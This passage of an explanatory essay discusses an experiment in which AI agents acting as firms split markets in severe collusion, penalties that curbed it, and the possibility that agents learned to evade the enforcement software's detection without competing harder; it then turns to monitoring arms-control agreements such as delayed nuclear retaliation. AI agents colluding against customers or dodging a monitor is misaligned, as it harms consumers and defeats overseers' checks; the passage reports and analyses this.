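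This is good evidence that penalties can change agents' joint behaviour when an instruction can't. It is weaker evidence that customers benefited, because the grades measure how far each firm specialised and how much of each market it held. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms often made about 80 units of their cheaper good and 5 of the other. At those quantities the price would be 57.5, lower than under ordinary competition, and the firms would earn slightly less, but the split would still count as severe collusion. The enforcement software also looked for market division, so agents may have learned to avoid that pattern without competing any harder.

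Fines and suspensions also require an authority above the firms, and no such authority exists above two nuclear powers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries have nevertheless cooperated against shared technological dangers, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They say such cooperation needs a common understanding of the problem, agreed limits, a way to monitor them and a credible punishment for breaking them.

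Monitoring would probably be the hardest part of an agreement to wait an hour before retaliating. Inspectors can count missiles, but a country could remove a delay from its software in minutes, and neither side would want to show the other its code. The agreement would be easier to check if the delay were physical, for instance if crews stored warheads some distance from the missiles. The countries would then have to accept that their weapons might not survive a real surprise attack.
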